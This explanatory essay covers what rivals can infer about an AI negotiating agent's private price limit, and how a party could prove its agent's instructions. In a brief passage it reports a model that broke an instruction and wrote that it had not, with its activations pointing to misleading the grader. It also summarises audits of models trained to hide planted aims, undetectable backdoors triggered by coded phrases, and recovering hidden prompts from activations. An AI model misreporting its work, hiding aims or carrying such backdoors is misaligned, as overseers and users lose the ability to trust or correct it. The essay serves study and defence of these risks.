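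The classifier therefore did better with the results of running the model than with its weights. There were too few datasets to be confident that the 42 per cent is above chance. Rane also suspects his statistics missed information, because they measured the size of the changes to the weights but not their direction.

Matching a version to its exact dataset was much easier when the classifier had already seen another version trained on that dataset. It then did this perfectly from the weights, even when the two versions had learned from largely different examples. An opponent with last year's negotiator might be able to tell that this year's came from the same source of data, but that alone would not reveal that the restaurant would pay $1.80.

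### Rehearsing against a copy

An opponent who has the weights can also run the model. A buyer can write a system prompt like one a seller might have used, then bargain with their copy as often as they like. After a few thousand practice negotiations, the buyer would know how the model tends to open, how quickly it concedes and what it does when someone threatens to leave.

This knowledge is useful even if the buyer never learns the seller's limit. For example, someone who could rehearse against GPT-4.1 could search for the messages that most often push it past its limit, as o3 sometimes did in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. They wouldn't need its weights, since anyone can pay OpenAI to run the model. Having the weights mainly lets the buyer rehearse in private, without a fee for each run, and see the exact probability of every word the model might have written.

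Rehearsals also help the buyer interpret the real negotiation. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(*r* | offers, weights) ∝ P(*r*) × Σ P(*c* | *r*) P(offers | *c*, weights)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(*r*) is how likely the buyer thought each limit *r* was before the talks. The sum, Σ, covers every context *c* that the seller's agent might have received. For each context, P(*c* | *r*) is how likely a seller with limit *r* is to write it, and the last term is how often the model makes the observed offers when it gets that context. The buyer calculates the right-hand side for each possible limit, then scales the results to add up to 1.

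Only the last term depends on the weights, and the buyer can measure it by running the copy. The buyer has to estimate the other two from what they know about sellers.

Suppose the seller's limit is either 60 or 80, with equal probability, and the agent opens at 100. The buyer believes that three sellers in four use a plain prompt and the rest add an instruction to bargain hard. The buyer tries each combination many times and counts how often the copy opens at 100:

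| Seller's limit | Plain prompt | Prompt to bargain hard | Average for this mix of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 80 | 50% | 90% | 60% |

The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for a limit of 60 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for a limit of 80. The probability that the limit is 80 is therefore 0.30 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.75. If the agent had opened at any other price, that probability would have been one third.

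The buyer initially lacked 1 bit of information about the limit, which had two equally likely values. The opening offer supplies about an eighth of that bit on average. Later offers would supply more, but each depends on the offers before it, so the buyer has to simulate whole sequences instead of treating each offer as independent evidence.

### How the prompt can hide the limit

The 0.75 depends on the buyer's guess about which prompts sellers use. After an opening of 100, the chance that the limit was 80 would be 83 per cent if every seller used the plain prompt, and 64 per cent if every seller asked for hard bargaining. The buyer can't find out which figure is right by running more rehearsals, because they show how the model responds to each prompt, not which prompt the seller wrote.

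If the prompt orders every seller to open at 100, the buyer learns nothing from the opening offer. The copy opens at 100 in every run, whatever the limit, so the probability of each limit stays at one half. A seller could extend this tactic with a fixed schedule of offers, such as 100, 95, 90 and so on. The buyer would then learn nothing until the schedule reached 80, where a seller with a limit of 80 has to stop and a seller with a limit of 60 can continue.

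Software that enforces a limit can make that limit easier to spot. In *TERMS-Bench*, a test by Zhang and colleagues, the opposing program draws each price at random around a target. If the draw lies beyond its limit, the program offers the limit instead. Its offers therefore cluster at the limit, and an observer who knows the formula should become much surer of the limit after seeing an offer at that price, especially late in the talks. A scaffold that corrected a language model's offers in the same way would produce the same pattern.

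Negotiating programs made inferences like these before language models existed. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) builds on a method Hindriks and Tykhonov published in 2008, which keeps a list of possible preferences and revises the probability of each after every offer, assuming the opponent concedes gradually. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) instead has a language model play the opponent, guided by the negotiation so far, and tells it to be optimistic when unsure. A buyer who has the seller's weights can measure how the seller behaves instead of relying on such assumptions, but must still guess the seller's prompt.

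An opponent could also try to reconstruct the prompt from the model's output. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) found that a model's probabilities for its next word reveal a surprising amount about the text before it. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) used the probabilities over several steps to recover hidden system messages as well as users' prompts.

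A buyer in a negotiation normally sees only the agent's messages. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) also works from text alone, but its method for recovering a system prompt assumes an attacker who can question the service repeatedly and collect many answers. Buyers could do this with a shop whose agent uses one prompt for thousands of customers, but not with someone selling a single piano. A reconstruction could also get most of the wording right and the price wrong.

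### Finding aims that a model conceals

Rehearsals show how a model behaves in the situations the buyer thinks to try. They could easily miss a trained habit, such as favouring a particular supplier, that appears only in unusual situations. Researchers who check models for dangerous aims have the same difficulty, so they practise on models in which someone has planted an aim.

The best-known exercise is an audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. This aim produced dozens of odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives the examples of putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found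 it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that not every team succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours.

A human team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer, so researchers now often use AI agents as the investigators. In 2026 Anthropic had agents audit a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation of this kind. Agents with a tool that turns a model's activations into written explanations identified the motivation in 12 per cent of runs without seeing the training data, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Agents that could only talk to the model, or that used an older tool for breaking activations into features, essentially never identified it.

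Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models for a broader comparison of methods. They gave each model one of 14 planted behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to confess. An investigating agent then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is generous, since a real opponent wouldn't know which guess to believe.

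The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool removes the markers that identify the text as a conversation and has the model continue the openings of many different documents. Models that refuse to discuss a behavior in conversation sometimes write about it in these documents. Tools that read activations helped less, and on some models the agent did worse with them because it followed false leads.

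The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behavior and had also had the stronger training against confessing. A bargaining agent trained on records of past deals would have learned from examples too, so the lower figure may better indicate how well an opponent would do.

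### Training a model to describe itself

Some researchers try to make a model report what it has learned. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when a message contained a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any version, to make that version name its topic.

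On 100 versions that the adapter had not been trained on, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 when the models were asked directly. The adapter needed neither the secret code nor the training data. But an adapter trained to name topics was almost useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model and a wider range of planted behaviors. One group of behaviors was rules for making choices, such as always buying the cheapest home, which is similar to a rule a firm might train into a purchasing agent. With the resulting adapter, the investigating agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs on the 56 models from Sheshadri and colleagues. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 per cent for the next-best method, but the benchmark's own results include a tool that reached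 58.0 per cent, so the adapter's lead may be as small as one point.

They also tried the adapter on a replica of the model from the 2025 audit. With the adapter, the replica's output disclosed 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with two without it, but never mentioned the aim that connected them. For an opponent trying to predict what an agent will do in a new situation, a list of habits is a poorer guide than the reason behind them.

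The adapter also often produces false reports, describing a behavior from its training when the model has none of them. An opponent who trained an adapter on agents with planted price floors might get a report of a floor that doesn't exist and turn down a reasonable price while holding out for it.

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that the original method also quickly memorises the models it trains on and works less well on models fine-tuned with different settings. They improved it by averaging the weights of two tuned models and training the adapter to describe the behaviours of both. This raised the rate of correct descriptions on the same 56-model benchmark by 4.7 percentage points. Such robustness would be important in practice because an opponent seldom knows what settings a rival's developer used.

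### Comparing a model with its original

Other methods compare a fine-tuned model with its public original. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts one set of weights from the other and finds the few directions that account for most of the change. These directions correlate strongly with newly learned behaviors. Finding them requires only the two sets of weights, but an investigator still has to run the model on some text to learn what a direction does.

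Kocher and colleagues compare the scores the two models give each possible next word. A model trained on documents about baking may favour the word "cake" even in a text about something else. Similarly, a model trained on one manufacturer's sales might favour that firm's product names or usual prices.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train the public model until its activations match the suspect model's on ordinary text. Ordinary text rarely contains whatever triggers a hidden behavior, so the retrained model doesn't learn that behavior. The two models then differ on prompts that contain the trigger and on prompts with a similar meaning, so an investigator can get close to the trigger without guessing its exact words.

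*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven models it tested from the 56-model benchmark. The researchers screened 13 models and kept those that reliably showed their planted behavior when prompted and showed it much more often than the original model did. The result therefore provides little evidence about behaviors that are weak or appear only occasionally.

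None of the methods in the table below used the suspect model's training data, but nearly all of them involved running it:

| Method | What the investigator needs besides the suspect's weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics (Rane) | Other tuned models with known training data | Right domain in 42% of cases (20% by chance) |
| Weight differences (*Watch the Weights*) | The original model, and runs to interpret the differences | Main directions of change correlate with new behaviors |
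| Word scores (Kocher and colleagues) | The original model, and runs of both on unrelated text | About a third of planted biases |
| Document writing (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Many runs | Planted behavior found in 58% of runs |
| Self-description (Shenoy and colleagues) | The original model, nearly 600 tuned models with known behaviors, and runs | Planted behavior found in 59% of runs |
| Written explanations of activations (The Decoder) | Runs, and a tool trained to explain activations | Central aim found in 12% of runs |

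These methods require running the model, which anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do. Today's evidence is therefore mostly about how a copy behaves and what its activations contain in contexts the investigator supplies. Activations from the real negotiation differ because they come from the seller's own context.

### What a search can't rule out

A model may contain a hidden rule even if an opponent searches it and finds none. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no practical search could detect one. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly changing its input. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers a tiny adjustment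 to their applications, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

One of their results applies to any classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories. The dishonest trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of the key can produce. Without the key, finding an input on which the altered model and the original disagree would take an unreasonable amount of time. Like modern cryptography, the proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This method hides the backdoor from someone who can only test the model, but someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check, even though they couldn't trigger it.

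Their stronger result is that even a reader with all of the weights and training data has no efficient way to tell the altered model from an honestly trained one. The trainer follows the normal procedure but tampers with the random numbers. The proof applies only to certain simple networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the rest. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, including one that underlies newer forms of encryption, are too hard to solve efficiently.

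The full-access theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues rules out a general guarantee that a careful enough inspection of any model will find whatever is there. It doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a bargaining agent, because language models have many layers and training adjusts all of them. They also call the result a proof of concept, and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

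Both restaurants in the earlier example would inherit any backdoor in the model they downloaded. Whoever trained the model could have taught it to accept any price from a seller whose message contained a coded phrase. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a user can sometimes disarm a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. A restaurant might try something similar by having another program paraphrase each message before its agent reads it, though the phrase could survive the rewording.

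The theorem is less of an obstacle to an opponent looking for a seller's limit, because it protects behavior that appears only when someone supplies the key. A trained floor that applied to ordinary buyers would affect ordinary negotiations, so an opponent could discover it by rehearsing with a copy of the agent. To keep such a floor secret, the seller would have to make it depend on a key and put the key in the agent's private instructions. If that could be done in a language model, the floor would be in the weights, but an opponent who rehearsed without the key would never see it.

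## What could an opponent learn by examining the agent while it runs?

The two restaurants' agents have the same weights, but their activations differ while they run, because each model computes its activations from its context and the two contexts contain different ceilings. The activations could contain all 3 bits of information that the wholesaler couldn't get from the weights.

An opponent who can examine an agent while it runs can often read its prompt as ordinary text, which is much easier than interpreting its activations. Activations become important when the opponent can't read the prompt or the prompt doesn't contain the agent's actual limit. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) suggest how activations could be exposed without the text, for example through a leaked cache of saved values or an interface that reveals them.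 The prompt may not contain the actual limit if the agent has worked one out for itself or won't keep to the one it was given.

### Recovering the prompt from activations

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, for the standard kind of language model, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it runs. For example, "Pay no more than $1.20" and "Pay no more than $2.40" lead to different activations at the last word, as do any two different prompts short enough for the model to process. This holds even though the model blends many words into each list and some of its internal steps discard information.

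To see why, let *D* be the squared distance between two fixed prompts' activations at the last word. *D* is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is zero either for every choice of weights or only on an infinitely thin set of them, which has no volume, just as a line has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which *D* isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility. Developers start training from random weights, which have zero probability of being in the thin set, and the usual training steps don't move them into it.

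The proof assumes smooth internal functions, starting weights drawn from a continuous range, and a finite number of training steps of limited size. Its result can fail if someone deliberately gives two words identical internal codes. The proof doesn't cover weights that a developer has rounded to save memory, so the researchers also tested real models. They found no matches in about 5 billion comparisons between prompts, and none in the rounded models they tried.

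Knowing that only one prompt fits the activations doesn't reveal which one it is. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the difficulty as computing the single correct answer efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues do this one token at a time, which works because the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. Suppose an opponent has already recovered "Pay no more than $1." They run a copy of the model on those words plus each possible next token in turn, until the activations match the ones they obtained. If "80" matches, they have found the limit.

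For a prompt of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *V*, this takes at most *T* × *V* trials, whereas testing whole prompts could take *V* to the power *T*. Trying the most likely tokens first, as estimated mathematically, makes it faster. On GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, the method recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens perfectly, in 28 seconds on average, compared with about 65 minutes when trying tokens in random order. With a rounded version of Llama-3.1-8B, prompts of ten tokens took about nine minutes. At that pace, a system prompt of 1,000 tokens would take about 15 hours on one graphics card.

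To recover the prompt, the opponent needs the model's weights and its activations at every position in one layer. The proof implies that the last position's activations would be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave a practical method to future work. Prompts can also leak, at least approximately, through a model's ordinary output.

An opponent who has a copy of the model and recovers the prompt has two of the three inputs that determine the agent's effective limit, *r*. They can rehearse against the copy with the real instructions instead of guesses. They still lack the third input, the scaffold's contribution.

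The distinction between weights and activations also matters in privacy law. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the original text into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues respond that this reasoning doesn't extend to activations, which they call "the prompt in disguise". They want companies to protect stored activations as they would the user's own words.

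### Turning activations into descriptions

An opponent who recovers the prompt learns the words that went into the model, but not what the model has worked out from them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) try to put the contents of an activation into plain English.

They start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to produce the original activation. If *h* is the original and *ĥ* is the reconstruction, the error is

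‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and earns more reward for those that lead to a smaller error. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to get closer to the original.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never processed an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of short pieces of text. They measure progress on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Training on the summaries raises the pair's score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

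This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their paragraphs. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions recovered facts from the context, including a user's occupation when the text implied it. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and the descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in other languages, and this finding supports the descriptions.

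In another case, a user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, and the researchers rigged the model's calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied on that figure. A separate technique, which traces how parts of an activation contribute to the output, supported the same explanation. A bargaining agent might likewise settle on a ceiling early and keep using it after a new price arrives.

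Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the descriptions contain by editing some of them. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the description captured something that affected the choice, although the setup was fragile and the original behavior didn't seem to recur on Anthropic's public service.

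### Why an exact price is hard to read

The descriptions are least reliable about specific details, which are what an opponent would most want. Claims about the general theme are more likely to be right. The descriptions often contain false claims about the text, and these didn't become less frequent with training. For example, a description produced from a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. A description of the rice buyer's activations might correctly refer to a price ceiling but give the wrong price.

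A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring words. Deleting true claims also usually damages the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this test is too noisy to settle whether a single claim, such as "the limit is $1.80", is true.

An opponent might prefer to ask directly for the most the buyer will pay. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about activations. The models' scores shifted by up to ten per cent when the researchers reworded a question, and the models sometimes confidently made up answers. A model asked for a price may therefore give a plausible one even if the activation doesn't contain it.

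None of these tests involved a negotiator. A direct test would give an agent many different limits, record its activations, and train a simple program to predict each limit from them. Some success would be unsurprising, since activations preserve the whole prompt. A more informative test would check whether activations predict the worst offer the agent actually accepts better than the limit in its prompt does. If they did, someone reading them could tell when an agent was about to concede.

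### Limits that the agent doesn't write down

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, including those in Bergemann and colleagues' simulator. An opponent who could read this private text would usually find the agent's limit in it. But the text can omit things that affect the agent's behavior. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the grader, which nothing it wrote mentioned.

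Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for such unwritten content with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to an activation affects the words the model produces, at that point and later, and average the effect over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix *J* for each layer of the model, which converts an activation *h* into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

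scores = softmax(*W* norm(*J h*))

Here *W* is the model's own matrix for turning its final activations into words, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns them into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that an activation like this generally makes the model more likely to produce.

When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Only 49 appeared in the answer. An agent that silently multiplied a quantity by a unit cost to get its limit might expose that limit the same way, before making any offer.

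The words in the lens can also affect the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and the lens shows "spider". When the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the activations with "ant", the answer changed to 6. Replacements like this worked in 70 per cent of 50 tests on Sonnet 4.5.

An opponent would find a price harder to read than a concept such as "spider". The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and a price such as $1.80 usually takes several. In another test, replacing one small number with another often failed to change the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may represent small numbers in a way the lens doesn't capture, or may calculate with them elsewhere.

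The lens also misses a lot. The part of an activation that it can translate into words accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation and holds about 25 tokens at a time. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were visible at any point, and older ones dropped out. In a long negotiation over price, quantity and delivery, the price ceiling might be visible in some rounds but not others.

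A number can even guide the model's behavior without appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue a passage with lines of roughly equal length. It broke its own lines in the right places, which required tracking their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When they asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens throughout the passage. An agent that routinely turns down high prices might likewise show no ceiling in the lens until someone asks what it is.

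### Reading private values from brain scans

Anthropic compares activations to neural activity in a human brain, and economists have tried to read people's private values from brain activity too. In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, Krajbich and colleagues (2009) studied how a group decides whether to pay for something all its members will share, such as a security guard for a block of flats. Residents who expect to pay more if they admit to wanting a guard have a reason to understate its value to them.

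Economists had already proved that no rules based only on what people report can always lead to the efficient decision, make honesty each person's best policy whatever the others do, cover the cost exactly, and also leave nobody expecting to lose. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved a similar result for a buyer and a seller.

In each round of the experiment, each person learned how much a shared good was worth to them, which was either a low amount ($0 to $2) or a high amount ($8 to $10). Each person reported a value, and the group got the good if the reported values added up to more than its cost of $5 per member. A scanner recorded each person's brain activity as they looked at their value on a screen, and a program used the recording to guess whether the value was high or low. If the group got the good, each person paid a tax based on their report and the program's guess, and the tax was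 higher when the two disagreed. The group shared any surplus or shortfall.

The researchers told participants to expect the program's guesses to be right 60 per cent of the time, the rate in an earlier trial. They were right only 56 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Even so, people with high values told the truth 99.5 per cent of the time, and people with low values 96.5 per cent. The group earned 93 per cent of what it could have earned if everyone's values had been known, compared with 23 per cent under the best possible rules without scans.

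A simplified version of the tax shows how such a weak signal can work. Suppose a lie saves someone $1, and anyone whose report disagrees with the scan pays a fine *F*. If the scan is right with probability *a*, a liar pays the fine with probability *a* and an honest person pays it with probability 1 − *a*. Lying therefore adds (2*a* − 1)*F* to the average fine, so telling the truth is cheaper on average if *F* is greater than 1/(2*a* − 1).

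| Accuracy of the scan | Fine needed to deter a $1 lie |
|---|---|
| 50% | No fine works |
| 56% | More than $8.33 |
| 60% | More than $5.00 |
| 75% | More than $2.00 |
| 90% | More than $1.25 |

Honest people bear some of the risk, because a scan that is 60 per cent accurate wrongly contradicts two honest reports in five. The researchers calculated that their rules leave both types of participant better off on average only when accuracy is above 60 per cent, so at 56 per cent some might have done better to stay out. Participants took part honestly because they believed in the scan, which they guessed, on average, had been right 64 per cent of the time. The main experiment had only ten participants, and the program had to distinguish only two widely separated values.

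In a later thesis, Krajbich proved that any informative signal of value can overcome the classic impossibility results. An AI agent's activations might provide such a signal. A reading that told a high limit from a low one six times in ten would be useless for naming a price, but it might make honest disclosure worthwhile if both sides had agreed to penalties beforehand.

However, the researchers in this experiment chose each person's value, showed it on the screen and paid out accordingly, so the scan only had to detect what the person had just seen. A restaurant controls what its agent sees, so even a perfect reading might reveal only the figure in the mandate, which can be lower than the most the restaurant would pay.

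### Limits kept outside the model

A restaurant can also withhold its limit from the model and have code in the scaffold block any purchase above $1.80. If the prompt says only to buy rice as cheaply as possible, the activations won't contain the limit, and an opponent who studied the model might wrongly conclude that the agent would pay $2.50.

The model's activations may start to reveal the limit once the code enforces it. If the code blocks a purchase at $1.90 and tells the model why, that message enters the context, and later activations can reveal that the limit is below $1.90. A restaurant could avoid this by having the code end the talks without explanation.

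Similarly, if an agent looks up the restaurant's ceiling for each product in a database only when a supplier quotes a price, its activations won't contain the figure until then. An opponent with access to the whole system could read the code and the database without needing interpretability. But if a manager has to approve every purchase above $1.80, the real limit depends on the manager's decision, which isn't stored in the system and may not have been made yet.

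The agent may not have worked out its own limit yet, just as the retailer in Liang and Xu's experiment hadn't at the start of the talks. Before it calculated the limit, its activations would contain the prices and the demand forecast but perhaps no limit. An opponent who recovered those inputs could calculate the correct maximum, but couldn't be sure the agent would get the same answer.

Even when the limit is in the prompt, a recording of the agent's activations can go out of date. Activations depend only on the text so far, so a recording from the third round can't contain a ceiling that the restaurant sends in the sixth. An opponent who reads a limit of $1.80 in the morning may face an agent with a limit of $2.00 that afternoon, and would also need proof that it was the same agent.

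## Can a party prove what its agent has been told?

Sometimes a principal wants the other side to know its agent's limit, but the other side may not believe it. Suppose a buyer tells her AI agent to pay no more than $80 for a used desk, and the seller would accept as little as $70. If the seller were sure that the agent couldn't go above $80, he would have no reason to hold out for $95. But any buyer can claim a low limit, so the seller needs a way to check the claim.

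The agent's effective limit depends on its weights, context and scaffold, so a full proof would have to cover all of these:

- **Weights:** the model that answers him is the one the buyer has named.
- **Context:** the prompt contains the $80 limit, and nothing else in it cancels that limit, such as "but go to $95 if he walks away".
- **Scaffold and tools:** no code or tool result raises the limit.
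- **Later instructions:** the buyer can't send the agent a new figure during the talks.

### Showing the prompt

The buyer could send the seller her agent's prompt. Some AI companies already publish prompts, as Anthropic does with the system prompts for its Claude apps. Published prompts describe how a company wants its model to behave, but outsiders usually can't tell whether the text matches what a particular server is running. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the hidden prompt among the things that customers of closed models can't verify, along with which model ran and how much it was allowed to reason. A general prompt also wouldn't contain the $80, because that figure comes from the individual buyer.

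The company that runs the model could also sign a record of each request and reply, as *AEX* (2026) proposes for hosted models. These records would expose many cases in which someone had altered a message on the way. They wouldn't prove that there was no hidden prompt or that a particular set of weights produced the reply, and a dishonest company could sign a false record.

### Fixing the prompt in advance

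A cryptographic commitment fixes a text without revealing it. The buyer's software adds a long random number, called a salt, to the prompt and runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. She sends the seller only that string. If she later shows him the prompt and the salt, he can run them through the same function and compare the result with the string she sent. She can't change the $80 in the meantime, because finding another text that produces the same string is practically impossible.

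The salt prevents the seller from guessing the limit by hashing the same prompt with $79, $80, $81 and so on until one hash matches.

A commitment takes almost no effort to make, and the seller has to trust only the hash function. But it proves only that the buyer had chosen a text by a certain time. She may never have given that text to her agent, or she may have given the agent other instructions as well.

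She can also prove facts about the committed figure while keeping it secret. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) describes agents that show an offered price lies within a private range by using a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a statement without revealing the information behind it. The same technique could make a refusal credible. If the seller asked for $85, the buyer's agent could prove that $85 was above the committed limit without revealing anything else. But he could then ask for $82, and after trying a few more prices he would know that the limit was about $80.

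### Attesting the running program

The buyer can use special hardware to connect the prompt with a running agent. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a trusted execution environment, or enclave, as an isolated part of a computer that protects a program's code and data while it runs. The hardware hashes the program when it loads, and can then produce a report of the hash, signed with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The seller checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the program he expected. This is called remote attestation because he doesn't need access to the machine.

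In the desk example, the enclave could load the weights, the scaffold and the prompt, and its report could cover all three. The seller would then have good evidence that a known model had received the $80 instruction. If the buyer wanted to keep the figure secret, the program could be written to start only if the prompt matched her commitment.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows what it stands for. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, an agent with private code can prove that something ran correctly, but not that the code has any particular property. The survey suggests having a language model inspect the code inside an enclave and publish a verdict tied to the code's hash. The seller would then depend on that model's judgement, because the attestation would still be valid if the model missed a line that raised the limit to $95 after the third refusal.

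The report also covers only what the hardware loaded, but the agent keeps receiving messages afterwards. The seller has to confirm from the code that the buyer can't send new instructions, or that the program will notify him if she does. He also has to check the agent's tools, because if the agent can read the buyer's email, she can raise the limit by writing to herself.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents enclaves as an efficient alternative to zero-knowledge proofs, which need far more computation. But as Song notes, the seller has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract its secrets. The method also requires particular graphics processors and doesn't work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

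According to *VET Your Agent* (2025), enclaves are well suited to agents that run an open model themselves. If the buyer's agent instead calls a model on a company's server, an enclave on her side can't show what that server did with the request.

If the seller uses an AI agent too, that agent may judge such proof poorly. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains that a model performs the same calculation inside an enclave as outside one, so its context is its only source of information about its surroundings. A gullible agent might accept an unsupported claim that a message comes from a secure system. It would be safer to have ordinary code check the signature and give the agent the result.

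### Proving the model's calculation

Cryptography can also replace the special hardware. The company that runs the model publishes a commitment to its weights and attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced the reply from a committed input. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) does this without revealing the weights or activations to whoever checks the proof. The company still sees the prompt, so the buyer has to trust it with her $80 limit.

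Speed has been the main obstacle. The zkLLM system needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. *DiFR* (2025) takes this as the time for a single token and estimates 18 days for a reply of 2,000 tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) takes it as the time for 2,048 tokens, or about 0.4 seconds each. The lower figure seems more relevant to a finished conversation, because a model can process a finished text in one pass. On that basis, a short negotiation would take about 13 minutes to prove.

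Faster methods exist, but they have costs of their own:

| Method | Model's size | Time to make a proof | Size of proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Lightweight proofs | 7 billion weights | 6 milliseconds | about 3.4 MB | 12 milliseconds |
| Song | 0.6 billion weights | 450 seconds | 8 MiB | 10 milliseconds |

The first two rows come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Its method is faster because it relies on "separability assumptions" instead of purely cryptographic ones. Its proofs also contain some of the model's weights and activations, so the buyer would need to know that these don't reveal her limit. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists another system, Attestable, at 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. If that figure holds up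 in practice, speed may soon stop being the main difficulty.

The seller could also check a reply by rerunning the model with the same random choices. But Song points out that this requires the weights and the full text, so the seller would see the $80.

Song's own design comes closest to what the buyer needs, because the published commitment covers the hidden prompt as well as the weights. The provider answers as usual, then proves that a random sample of the calculations behind the reply was done correctly. If the $80 instruction were in the hidden prompt, changing it to $90 would change the commitment, and the seller could notice.

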